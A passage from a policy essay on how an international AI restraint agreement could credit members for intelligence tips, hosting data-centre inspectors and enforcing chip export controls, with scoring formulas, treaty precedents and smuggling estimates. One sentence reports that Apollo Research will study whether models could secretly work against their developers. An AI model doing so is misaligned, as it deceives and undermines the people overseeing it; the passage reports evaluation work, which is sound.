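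The North Korean case is a problem for any measure based on losses averted. The intelligence changed what the IAEA did, but North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If credit depended on the final result, the states that supplied the intelligence would get little, even though the failure was not their fault.

Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has its own reasons to do so. This partly solves the secrecy problem, because neither rival has to reveal its sources. But it leaves other governments unable to check an accusation and gives them no reason to collect intelligence themselves.

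### Planted and withheld tips

A member might plant a false tip to get inspectors into a rival's facility or to damage the rival's reputation. A government that planned to cheat might send many false tips about other sites to use up the quota of inspections. In the example, the source becomes less valuable as its false-alarm rate rises, and above about 31% the coalition would do better to ignore its alarms.

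If credit were too generous, a member could create violations in order to report them. Under the draft, an undeclared cluster breaks the rules if it is larger than 16 H100s, or about $500,000 worth of chips. If finding one earned much more than that, a member's intelligence agency could set up a cluster through a front company abroad and then report it.

Withholding a tip is harder to detect than planting one, because nobody else knows that the tip exists. A member might stay silent to protect a source, to shield an ally, or to trade the tip for a concession later. Basing credit on the value of a report gives it another reason to wait. In the table, a report about a site is worth 0.255 when the chance of a run there is 2% and 0.56 when it is 4%, so a member that expected suspicion to grow would earn more credit by reporting late. Crediting the first to report would discourage this only if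 the member thought that someone else might find the site.

### Confirmation, access or no credit

A coalition could give credit only after inspectors confirm a tip. The member would supply a location and an estimate of how likely a run is, and wouldn't have to reveal its source. Meteorologists have long scored forecasts in a way that would discourage exaggeration. Let *q* be the member's stated probability, and let *x* be 1 if inspectors find a run and 0 if they don't. Where the coalition's own estimate was 2%, the member's score would be

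(*x* − 0.02)² − (*x* − *q*)²

A member that believes there is a 25% chance that inspectors will find a run, and says so, gains about 0.40 if they do and loses about 0.06 if they don't. Its expected gain is 0.053. If it claimed 90% instead, it would expect to lose 0.37. A member that cares only about its score always does best by reporting honestly. But a member that planted a tip to get a look inside a rival's data centre might think the look was worth the penalty.

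Paying after confirmation has a precedent, though it rewards individuals and not states. Scher describes a whistleblower programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that offers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues note that paying AI whistleblowers could look like paying citizens to betray their countries. The method also rewards surveillance only when there are violations to find, so if nobody cheated, a member would receive no credit for even excellent surveillance. At the rates in the example, a member that watched 100 sites would average 1.6 confirmed finds a year, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so much of its credit would depend on luck.

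Payment for access avoids this. The coalition could credit a member for a fixed number of satellite images, or for electricity data from its own grid, whether or not they showed anything. Satellite images suit this method because companies already sell them at a market price and the coalition can test how well a member interprets them. It couldn't set a price for an informant in a defence ministry without learning too much about the informant. Payment for access also rewards inputs, so a member could fill its quota with images of places nobody suspected.

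The third option is to leave intelligence out of the accounts. If Scher and colleagues are right that states would watch for covert runs anyway, credit for collecting intelligence would fail the additionality test. This option also removes the rewards for duplicating, faking and manufacturing tips. But states with large intelligence services might do much of the most important work without recognition, and they would probably demand some informally.

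But states have less reason to share intelligence than to collect it. Finding a hidden site is useful to the state that finds it, while sharing the information puts its source at risk and mostly benefits others. Credit could therefore do more good as a reward for sharing. A reasonable arrangement would credit satellite images and power data at standard rates, give a modest bonus for confirmed tips, and leave all other secret intelligence uncounted. The bonus would have to be small enough that no agency could profit by planting a cluster and then reporting it, so it may be too small to persuade anyone to risk a good source.

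## Is hosting inspectors a contribution or a duty?

Many checks under an AI restraint agreement would take place inside data centres, so governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear material and missiles treat accepting checks on a state's own facilities as a duty. They differ on who pays, but none gives the host credit. The case for credit is stronger when a state hosts something that serves every member, such as a shared laboratory.

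### What inspectors would do in a data centre

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report describes the simplest kind of inspection, in which inspectors would visit a data centre, count the chips, look for signs of tampering, audit the site's security and install cameras. Governments could start almost immediately, because none of this needs new technology.

Counting a site's chips shows how much computing it could do, but not what it is doing. Most chips that run finished AI models can also train new ones. MIRI therefore suggests that data centres log what their chips do, and that inspectors rerun part of the logged work on hardware both sides trust. If the host claims its chips were answering users' questions, rerunning that work should produce the same answers.

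Inspectors would need to rerun only a small sample. Suppose 1% of the log entries are false and a rerun always exposes a false one. If inspectors pick 300 entries at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. That chance is about the same whether the log has a million entries or a billion.

The difficulty is that a rerun needs the host's models and data, which the host wants to keep secret. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to do it without handing them over:

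1. Devices on every cable between the cluster and the outside world compute a hash of the data that passes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The host keeps the original data.
3. Later, an auditor picks some of the fingerprints, and the host must send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks the data and gives the auditor only a result.

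Someone still has to do the rerun. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) offers three options. The host could do it inside an enclosure the inspectors control, the inspectors could do it inside an enclosure the host controls, or a zero-knowledge proof could show mathematically that the work followed the rules without revealing anything else about it.

Baker and colleagues expect that, without much more research, cheats could get around monitoring built into chips or attached to them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious effort, but not today. In the early years of an agreement, hosting would therefore mostly mean admitting people and cameras.

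### What hosting costs

A country that hosts inspectors needs staff to deal with them. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the Soviet Defence Ministry rushed to hire language graduates to work at a site with American inspectors. A country hosting inspections of its AI development would also need escorts who understood what the inspectors were asking to see.

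Downtime is easier to price. At the 2025 price, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million. If the chips last five years, each idle day wastes about $170,000. A chip count shouldn't require a complete shutdown, so the loss would probably be smaller.

The largest cost is probably lost secrets, which nobody can price well. An inspector might learn how a company trains its models and later join a competitor. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000–3 million. Many inspectors would therefore have a strong financial reason to move.

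Hosting inspectors is harder when military secrets are involved. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future agreements may cover some of it. Showing inspectors enough to prove compliance could then make a state less secure. If one cluster serves both an army and a weather service, the host has to separate the two workloads or expose the army's work.

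### Who pays under existing treaties

Under Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that owns chemical weapons pays to destroy them. It also pays for checks on their storage and destruction, unless the Executive Council of the treaty's enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), decides otherwise. But if another agreement between states already covers most of the checking, the OPCW can limit itself to additional checks, and members share that cost on the United Nations scale of assessments. The Convention's verification rules also require the owner to arrange its stores so that inspectors can easily reach the weapons.

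*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the template for agreements that let the IAEA check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under these agreements, a member state and the agency each bear their own costs. The agency repays a member's "extraordinary expenses" caused by a specific request only if it agreed to do so in advance. A non-member state must repay the agency's own safeguards costs in full. In both cases, the agency pays for extra measurements or samples that its inspectors ask for.

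The United States passes these repayments on to the companies that do the work. Under the federal regulation *§ 75.46 Expenses* (eCFR), the nuclear regulator tells companies which extraordinary expenses the IAEA will repay and how to document an inspector's request. Companies own many of the data centres that AI inspectors would visit, so an AI agreement would need a similar rule.

The INF Treaty had different rules for short visits and permanent monitoring. On short visits, the inspected side provided meals, lodging, work space and transport, according to the inspection protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty also let each side station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. For thirteen years, Americans lived beside a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. At these two sites, the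 inspecting side paid for its inspectors' stay and for the building materials, site preparation and telephone lines it asked the host to supply.

The host's share of the bill was largest where the treaty banned what the inspectors were checking. A state with chemical weapons paid for checks on weapons it had agreed to destroy, whereas nuclear power stations are legal, and the two missile plants could still ship missiles that the INF Treaty allowed. Three treaties are too few to show a rule, and the two INF sites were reciprocal, so neither side gained much. But nuclear safeguards are the closest model, because a declared data centre would also be legal under the MIRI draft. Under that model, the host would pay its ordinary costs and the common body would pay for unusual requests. These payments would cover the host's losses without raising its recorded contribution.

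### The argument that hosting earns nothing

An AI data centre needs inspecting because of what its owner could do with it. If a country had no AI chips, it would not need inspections. On this view, a host that admits inspectors is reducing a risk it created, and it deserves no more credit than a factory that tests its own emissions.

Crediting each inspection would also favour whoever has the most data centres. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coalition credits hosts with $20,000 per day of inspection and inspects every site for two days a year. A country with 300 sites would earn $12 million and a country with three would earn $120,000. The first country could earn still more by dividing its large sites into small ones, which would make cheating easier to hide. The MIRI draft instead asks members to consolidate their chips.

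Hosts also benefit, because their rivals have to admit inspectors too. If the United States and China each opened a similar number of sites, their credits would roughly cancel out.

### The reply

The emissions comparison works less well for computing than for chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train medical models or cyberweapons. A hospital group that trains models to read scans poses little danger, but its data centre might need the same inspection as a dangerous one.

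Hosting inspectors also burdens some hosts more than others. The 300 reruns in the earlier example would take up a larger share of a small data centre's time than of a large one's. A government that keeps its military computing in separate buildings loses less secrecy than one with a single national cluster.

These burdens could deter states from joining, since a state outside the agreement admits no inspectors and keeps its secrets. If a state expects heavy security losses, the other members might be better off giving it credit for hosting inspectors, even if they think hosting is only its duty, because it might otherwise stay out and admit none.

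That is a good argument for helping reluctant hosts, but a weaker one for giving credit per inspection. Small discounts on dues won't persuade a defence ministry to expose its work, and a host can exaggerate the value of secrets that outsiders aren't allowed to see. A coalition could do more by reducing the exposure. Under the IAEA template, the agency must avoid undue interference and protect industrial secrets, and a state may keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises while inspectors examine them. An AI coalition could also pay to separate military from commercial computing. It could check the expense against invoices, and the host would have less to hide.

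### Hosting for everyone

The duty argument fails when the host didn't create the risk. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that needs a data centre that can run private computations and has been verified by all sides. If Switzerland hosted such a site to check American and Chinese work, it would supply land, power and guards, and would probably attract spies. A country that hosted a laboratory or a regional base for inspectors would be in a similar position.

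Precedents for giving states credit for hosting are mixed. The test-ban organisation reduces a state's dues for building a monitoring station, but not for having it on its territory. At ITER, the host, the European Union, pays the largest share of the construction cost. One reason is that a large international project brings jobs and contracts, so a host may want it even without credit.

The INF Treaty is a different case because some of the American missiles were in Western Europe. Soviet inspectors could enter through airports such as Schiphol in the Netherlands and Ciampino in Italy. A companion agreement on Soviet inspections, in Officiële Bekendmakingen (1988), the Dutch government's official publications, names the United States as the inspected party. Under the inspection protocol, the United States, rather than the country where the missiles were based, therefore had to provide the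 inspectors' meals and transport.

Members could value a shared site by asking each government how much credit it would want for hosting, then choosing the lowest suitable offer. A government that wanted the jobs would ask for little, and one worried about spies would ask for more. No AI agreement does this, and the country that asked for the least might not be neutral enough for both the United States and China.

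A neutral site may also be unnecessary. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes that the inspected and inspecting sides each supply computers they trust, rerun the work and compare the results. If that worked, neither side would have to trust a machine supplied by a third country.

### AI companies as hosts

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These are voluntary arrangements between companies and evaluators that no treaty requires, but they give some idea of what hosts offer when they set the terms.

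On 15 October, Anthropic began hosting evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the team would have "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require them to remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that if METR thinks the company has removed too much, it can object publicly without revealing what was cut.

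OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

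Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have narrow assignments and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied in the same article that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, but not Altman's pledge. He seems right, based on the published terms.

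Desks and laptops for six people cost Anthropic almost nothing. Its contribution is giving up control over information, and the number of evaluating organisations is a poor measure of that. Such a count would rank OpenAI, which has four, above Anthropic, which gives its fullest access to one.

### Scoring access

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR has the highest level. A coalition could grade data-centre visits similarly, by whether inspectors could see the chips, read the logs and choose which work to rerun.

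It could then combine access with delay. As an illustration, let *g* be the share of the requested access that a host grants, *t* the number of hours it is late and *T* the delay at which a visit becomes worthless. The score for a visit would be

*g*·(1 − *t*/*T*)

with zero for anything later than *T*. If a host granted 80% of what inspectors asked for, 12 hours late, and *T* was 48, it would score 0.6. Averaging the scores instead of adding them would remove the advantage of having many data centres.

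Averaging is still a bad way to treat refusals. A host that fully opened 19 sites on time and refused the twentieth would score 0.95, although it might be hiding a training run at the twentieth. Two other approaches are better than deducting a few points. Under the IAEA template, a state may object to a particular inspector and the agency must propose another, but if repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's head can refer the matter to its Board. An agreement could also define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues note.

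A host could also improve its average by inviting inspectors to harmless sites. The technical body could prevent this by scoring only the visits it chose and starting the clock when it names a site. The INF Treaty set a similar clock for many short visits, requiring the host to get inspectors to the site within nine hours of learning which one they wanted to see. For AI, a host could admit inspectors to the lobby on time and then keep them there, so the clock should stop only when they reach the chips.

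A perfect record could also mean that nobody had asked to inspect anything. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states have historically not requested formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

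## How can export controls and chip interdiction be measured?

A state that seizes no smuggled AI chips may have deterred smugglers, or it may not have looked for any. Most of the evidence on how to tell the difference comes from the United States, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its main aim is to stay ahead of China, not to limit AI everywhere, but members of an AI restraint agreement would need the same kinds of licensing, customs and police work.

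### The work and its published figures

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American export controls. Companies apply for a licence to sell controlled goods abroad, and officials decide whether the buyer and the stated use are acceptable. They later visit some buyers to check that the goods are where they should be. Officers can hold or seize suspicious cargo, and investigators bring cases to prosecutors.

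The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* has figures for each of these, but they cover all controlled goods, not only chips. The licence and penalty figures are for calendar year 2025, and the rest are for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

| Work | Figure |
|---|---|
| Licensing | About 30,500 applications processed |
| End-use checks | 1,840 in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment |
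| Stopping cargo | 705 detentions and 232 seizures |
| Prosecution | 65 convictions |
| Penalties | About $324 million, up from $16 million in 2024 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security is small for this workload. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average agent's load at 26 cases and 19 leads. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's funding from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* bill would give the whole bureau $414.2 million, less than the $450 million the bureau requested.

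Such a large increase would show that Washington takes smuggling seriously, but not that it had hired enough agents. The bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, yet GAO found that it had no long-term plan for determining how many staff it needs. Even a headcount can be wrong, because it can include agents assigned to other work. In November 2026 The Atlantic reported that the department had moved export agents to the Commerce Secretary's security detail. According to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), three or four agents typically served at a time, only about 2% of a force of fewer than 200. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against the secretary.

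Fines are an unreliable measure of results because they depend heavily on whether a rich company breaks the rules. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. But one settlement, with the chip-design software company Cadence, made up $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. In February 2026, a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, came to more than twice the previous year's total. A state whose companies obey the rules collects nothing. Training exporters might prevent more violations, but it brings in no fines. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government-led training slowed as penalties rose.

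The number of checks doesn't show how well officials chose them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement*, published in May 2026, covered end-use checks in 2022 and 2023 on goods that might reach Russia or Belarus. It found weaknesses in how the bureau selected high-risk shipments, rated the results and followed up on likely violators. In November the inspector general opened a separate evaluation of how the bureau oversees advanced chips.

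Convictions are a poor guide to chip enforcement because they also cover other goods. The 2025 convictions include some for sending firearms to Mexico and others for sending aircraft parts to Venezuela. One defendant, in a case that combined aircraft exports with cocaine smuggling, received 192 of the year's 2,668 months of prison time. An AI agreement would need to count chip cases separately.

### How many chips get through

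*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper combines two estimates. The first starts from chips that allegedly left legal supply chains, based on indictments and press investigations, and comes to about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells, and comes to about 700,000.

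Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought around 140,000 chips into China in 2024, or about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's black-market estimate also borrows from CNAS's method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

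The biggest unknown is the share of diversion that investigators detect. Suppose they had confirmed 240,000 smuggled chips. If they detect 80% of diversion, the true total is 300,000, but if they detect 10%, it is 2.4 million. Epoch AI considered roughly this range of detection rates and settled on a median of about 25%, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two sets of allegations account for about 89% of the compute in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases. In March 2026 US prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through Southeast Asia. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth arrived. The other set concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. If journalists and prosecutors had missed those two, the table would show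 only about 11% as much compute, although just as many chips would have reached China.

Governments have since brought more cases. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. In October, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian computer company over an alleged scheme worth more than $300 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly named customers in Malaysia and Singapore to hide buyers in China. A US-run count of enforcement could easily miss the Taiwanese prosecution, for which Taiwan supplied the investigators and the court.

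These totals are far above the target CNAS (2023) proposed before large-scale smuggling had appeared. It suggested that smugglers should ideally get no more than tens or hundreds of AI chips into China each year. Even a few hundred chips would matter under the MIRI draft treaty, which requires monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

### Why seizures mislead

A simple model shows how seizures can fall as enforcement improves. Suppose a smuggler pays 1 for a shipment and can sell it for *R* in the forbidden country. If customs officers seize a share *q* of shipments, the smuggler expects to receive (1 − *q*)·*R* and loses money once

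*q* > 1 − 1/*R*

Epoch AI estimates that black-market chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At 1.5 times, smuggling becomes unprofitable once officers seize a third of shipments, and at 2 times, once they seize half. Transport costs and the risk of prison would lower both thresholds.

Smugglers pay different prices and accept different levels of risk, so attempts would probably fall gradually as the share of shipments seized, *q*, rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that smugglers would attempt 200 shipments a year through a country that seized none and would stop entirely if it seized half. If attempts fall linearly in between, smugglers attempt 200·(1 − 2*q*) shipments a year and officers seize 200·*q*·(1 − 2*q*).

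| Share seized | Attempts | Seizures | Shipments that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 10% (country A) | 160 | 16 | 144 |
| 25% | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 40% (country B) | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seizure counts are an ambiguous measure of enforcement. Two countries could each report 16 seizures while one lets through six times as many smuggled shipments as the other. A report of no seizures could come from a country that does nothing to enforce the controls or from one that has stopped all smuggling.

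Giving credit for seizures would make this worse. If B relaxed its checks from 40% to 25%, its seizures would rise from 16 to 25 and it would get more credit, even though three times as many shipments got through.

Smugglers can also change routes. B's checks deter 160 of the 200 shipments that smugglers would otherwise send through B. If half of those go through A instead, A faces 240 attempts, seizes 24 and lets 216 through. A's seizures rise by half even though its officers do nothing new. Crediting B with deterring all 160 shipments would overstate the value of its checks to the coalition, because 80 of them only moved to A.

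Another problem is that chips sold to a country may never arrive there. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that most advanced chips that companies record as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* cites figures from 2025 in which Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of the chips. However hard they work, Singapore's customs officers can't seize chips that never land there. But its police can investigate the company that placed the order, and they began doing so in February 2025.

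Counting the companies that a government blacklists has a similar weakness, because it treats every name as equal. In 2025, BIS added 142 names to its Entity List, whose members need a licence to buy controlled American goods. It added Megaspeed in November 2026, although Raj, in *Explained*, dates the American investigation to 2024. That listing adds one to the count however much it restricts the company, and its effect is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that it would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because it left out a provision aimed at chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, partly because a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

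### Counting chips instead of seizures

A better measure is how many of the chips that should be in a country are actually there. Epoch AI's figure for Megaspeed comes from this kind of comparison. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, since chips can be in storage or awaiting installation, but inspectors can use it to decide what to ask about.

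Under an AI restraint agreement, the technical body could estimate the share of registered chips that are missing by checking a random sample. Suppose a country's register lists 100,000 chips and inspectors look for 400 of them by serial number. If eight are missing, about 2% of the register is probably missing, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Unlike the number of seizures, this figure improves when enforcement improves, and smugglers who switch routes don't distort it.

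A sample is less useful for finding small violations. If inspectors found all 400 sampled chips, up to about 0.75% of the register, or 750 chips, could plausibly still be missing. If those were H100s in one secret cluster, they could reach the level of training that the MIRI draft prohibits in about 16 days. The sample would also miss chips that were never on the register, such as those from an undeclared factory.

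Random checks compete with targeted ones for the same inspectors. Officials who want to catch smugglers should visit the most suspicious buyers, but those visits provide little information about other buyers. For example, the US State Department checks what happens to exported weapons. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. If officials choose suspicious deals to check, the share of problems among all weapons exports could be far lower. A coalition could reserve perhaps a fifth of its checks for random visits and use only those for scoring.

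Governments in transit states have started to provide the access this would need. Singapore offered in November 2026 to help American officials check companies on its territory. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Both measures make it easier to find out whether chips have gone missing, though neither produces a seizure.

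### Grading national systems

International reviewers already grade this sort of enforcement in finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Experts from other governments review each country and grade it on four-step scales. They grade its legal compliance with each of 40 recommendations, from non-compliant to compliant, and its effectiveness in achieving 11 outcomes, such as investigating and prosecuting money laundering, from low to high.

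Countries have often scored better on their laws than on their effectiveness, and a combined grade would partly hide that gap. The reviewers also consider how much risk a country faces, so a country with few prosecutions can argue that it has little crime to prosecute. Chip enforcement scores should make the same allowance, so that a country no chips pass through doesn't lose points for never seizing any.

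Critics object that FATF reviews encourage governments to prepare for the assessors instead of fighting crime, and that small, poor countries struggle with the paperwork. A full round of reviews takes about a decade, which would be much too slow for AI. The effectiveness grades depend heavily on judgment, and members of an AI agreement might find it hard to accept a low grade from a rival's experts.

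The *Peddling Peril Index*, a private ranking by the Institute for Science and International Security, covers export controls more directly. It began in 2017, grew out of the institute's research on illegal nuclear trade, and ranks 200 countries, territories and other entities. The fourth edition, *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), uses 104 indicators in five areas: international commitment, legislation, ability to monitor and detect trade, ability to prevent proliferation financing, and adequacy of enforcement. The 2021 edition (Burkhard and Albright, 2021) also covered controls on goods passing through a country on their way elsewhere, the stage at which much chip smuggling takes place.

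The index is useful because outsiders can compile it from public information, without waiting for governments to agree on a review. Its weakness is that a single ranking lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. If each of the five areas were worth 20 points, a country with perfect laws and no enforcement could score 80, while a country that scored 15 in every area would get 75. The second country would probably be better at stopping smuggled chips. Good laws on nuclear equipment also don't show that officials can trace AI servers, and an index published every two years can miss a new smuggling route.

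The United States has started to judge other countries' enforcement too. Its rule of November 2026 requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which it considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. BIS will consider how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement when reviewing applications, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Because licences will depend partly on enforcement, Malaysia has a reason to enforce its controls that a published ranking wouldn't give it. But the United States sets the criteria alone, and a coalition would need criteria that China also accepted.

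### Lost sales and companies' costs

Counting only what the Netherlands spends on enforcement leaves out the sales ASML loses when the government refuses an export licence. But if a scheme counted such losses in full, they could far exceed every other contribution. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States banned their sale to China in April 2025. That is about 150 times the 2026 budget of the BIS enforcement unit.

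The H20 also shows how hard it is to estimate the cost of a control. Nvidia's earlier sales are an imperfect guide to what it lost, because the United States lifted the ban that July and China then restricted H20 imports itself, so later losses were not simply the result of American policy. Meanwhile, some Chinese buyers turned to smuggled chips, for which someone had already paid the manufacturer. If smuggling replaces legal sales, official figures greatly overstate the company's loss, and the chips still reach China.

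Lost revenue also overstates lost profit. Suppose a toolmaker turns down orders for ten machines at €200 million each, and each would have cost €120 million to build. Its lost revenue is €2 billion, but its lost profit is €800 million. If it sells six of the machines to other buyers at the same price, the lost profit falls to €320 million. The government could defend any of the three figures, and the highest is more than six times the lowest.

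Companies' estimates of lost sales deserve caution, because exporters want looser controls. The US China Business Council surveyed 31 American firms in August 2026, and its head, Sean Stein, said that licence delays had cost billions of dollars in business. Some cases had waited more than a year, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). The licensing bureau's average for 2025 was 62 days, but that figure leaves out applications still waiting. Current and former employees blamed part of the delay on the head of the bureau, who they said was screening every application himself. A coalition shouldn't credit a government for sales lost to slow paperwork.

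Several governments might also claim the same loss. If an American company can't sell a chip for $30,000, and would have paid a Taiwanese factory $5,000 to make it, the United States could claim $30,000 and Taiwan $5,000 for a single sale. Each should claim only the part that its own companies would have kept. Sometimes one state makes a rule and another bears the cost. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the November rule will immediately disrupt some Israeli chip designers, because they can't qualify for a status open to designers in many allied countries. If that happens, Israel has a better claim to the loss than the United States.

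The rule obliges data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, and companies pay for the lawyers and record-keeping. Powers (2026) worries in *Mind the Gap* that the burden on firms could become unmanageable as Commerce puts more emphasis on enforcement and engages less with industry. If compliance costs counted as a national contribution, a government could save its own money by giving companies less guidance, then claim their higher costs. Crediting a standard amount for each checked shipment would remove that incentive.

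The 1990 trade embargo on Iraq is a precedent for helping states that lose trade through collective enforcement, though not for giving them credit. The UN Security Council imposed it after Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, and it hurt Iraq's neighbours and trading partners far more than most countries. Article 50 of the UN Charter lets a state with special economic problems of this kind consult the Council, but doesn't promise it any money. Richer governments organised aid outside the UN's budget, and most went to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, whose cooperation mattered most to the donors. Other countries that asked for help got much less.

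A coalition on AI could agree on such aid in advance, which would be fairer than leaving it to donors. Taiwan and the Netherlands would probably need reassurance before they gave up large sales. A published estimate of the loss might be enough for a rich state whose companies can sell the same products elsewhere.

### Whether motive matters

American chip controls serve American interests. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new licence requirement in the five countries if they meet reporting rules, so an American cloud company can install chips in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) argues that export controls are turning into a broader instrument of trade policy. China could reasonably object to a scheme that rewarded the United States for measures designed to hold China back, many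 of which Washington would have adopted without any agreement.

The reply is that a control has the same effect whatever its motive. A chip that never reaches a secret cluster can't train a dangerous model there, whether an official blocked the sale out of concern for humanity or to help an American company. This seems right, but the effect has to be one the agreement is meant to produce. If a control moves chips from an unmonitored Chinese data centre to an equally unmonitored American one, China has less compute, but the risk of a prohibited training run is no lower.

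A government's motive for imposing a control also helps predict how long the control will last. The United States tightened its chip controls in April 2025 and relaxed some of them in January 2026, when it moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for some advanced chips, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). A government that uses a control as leverage in negotiations may drop it in exchange for concessions. Relaxing a control can also reduce the number of recorded violations without any change in behavior, because some sales that were illegal become legal.

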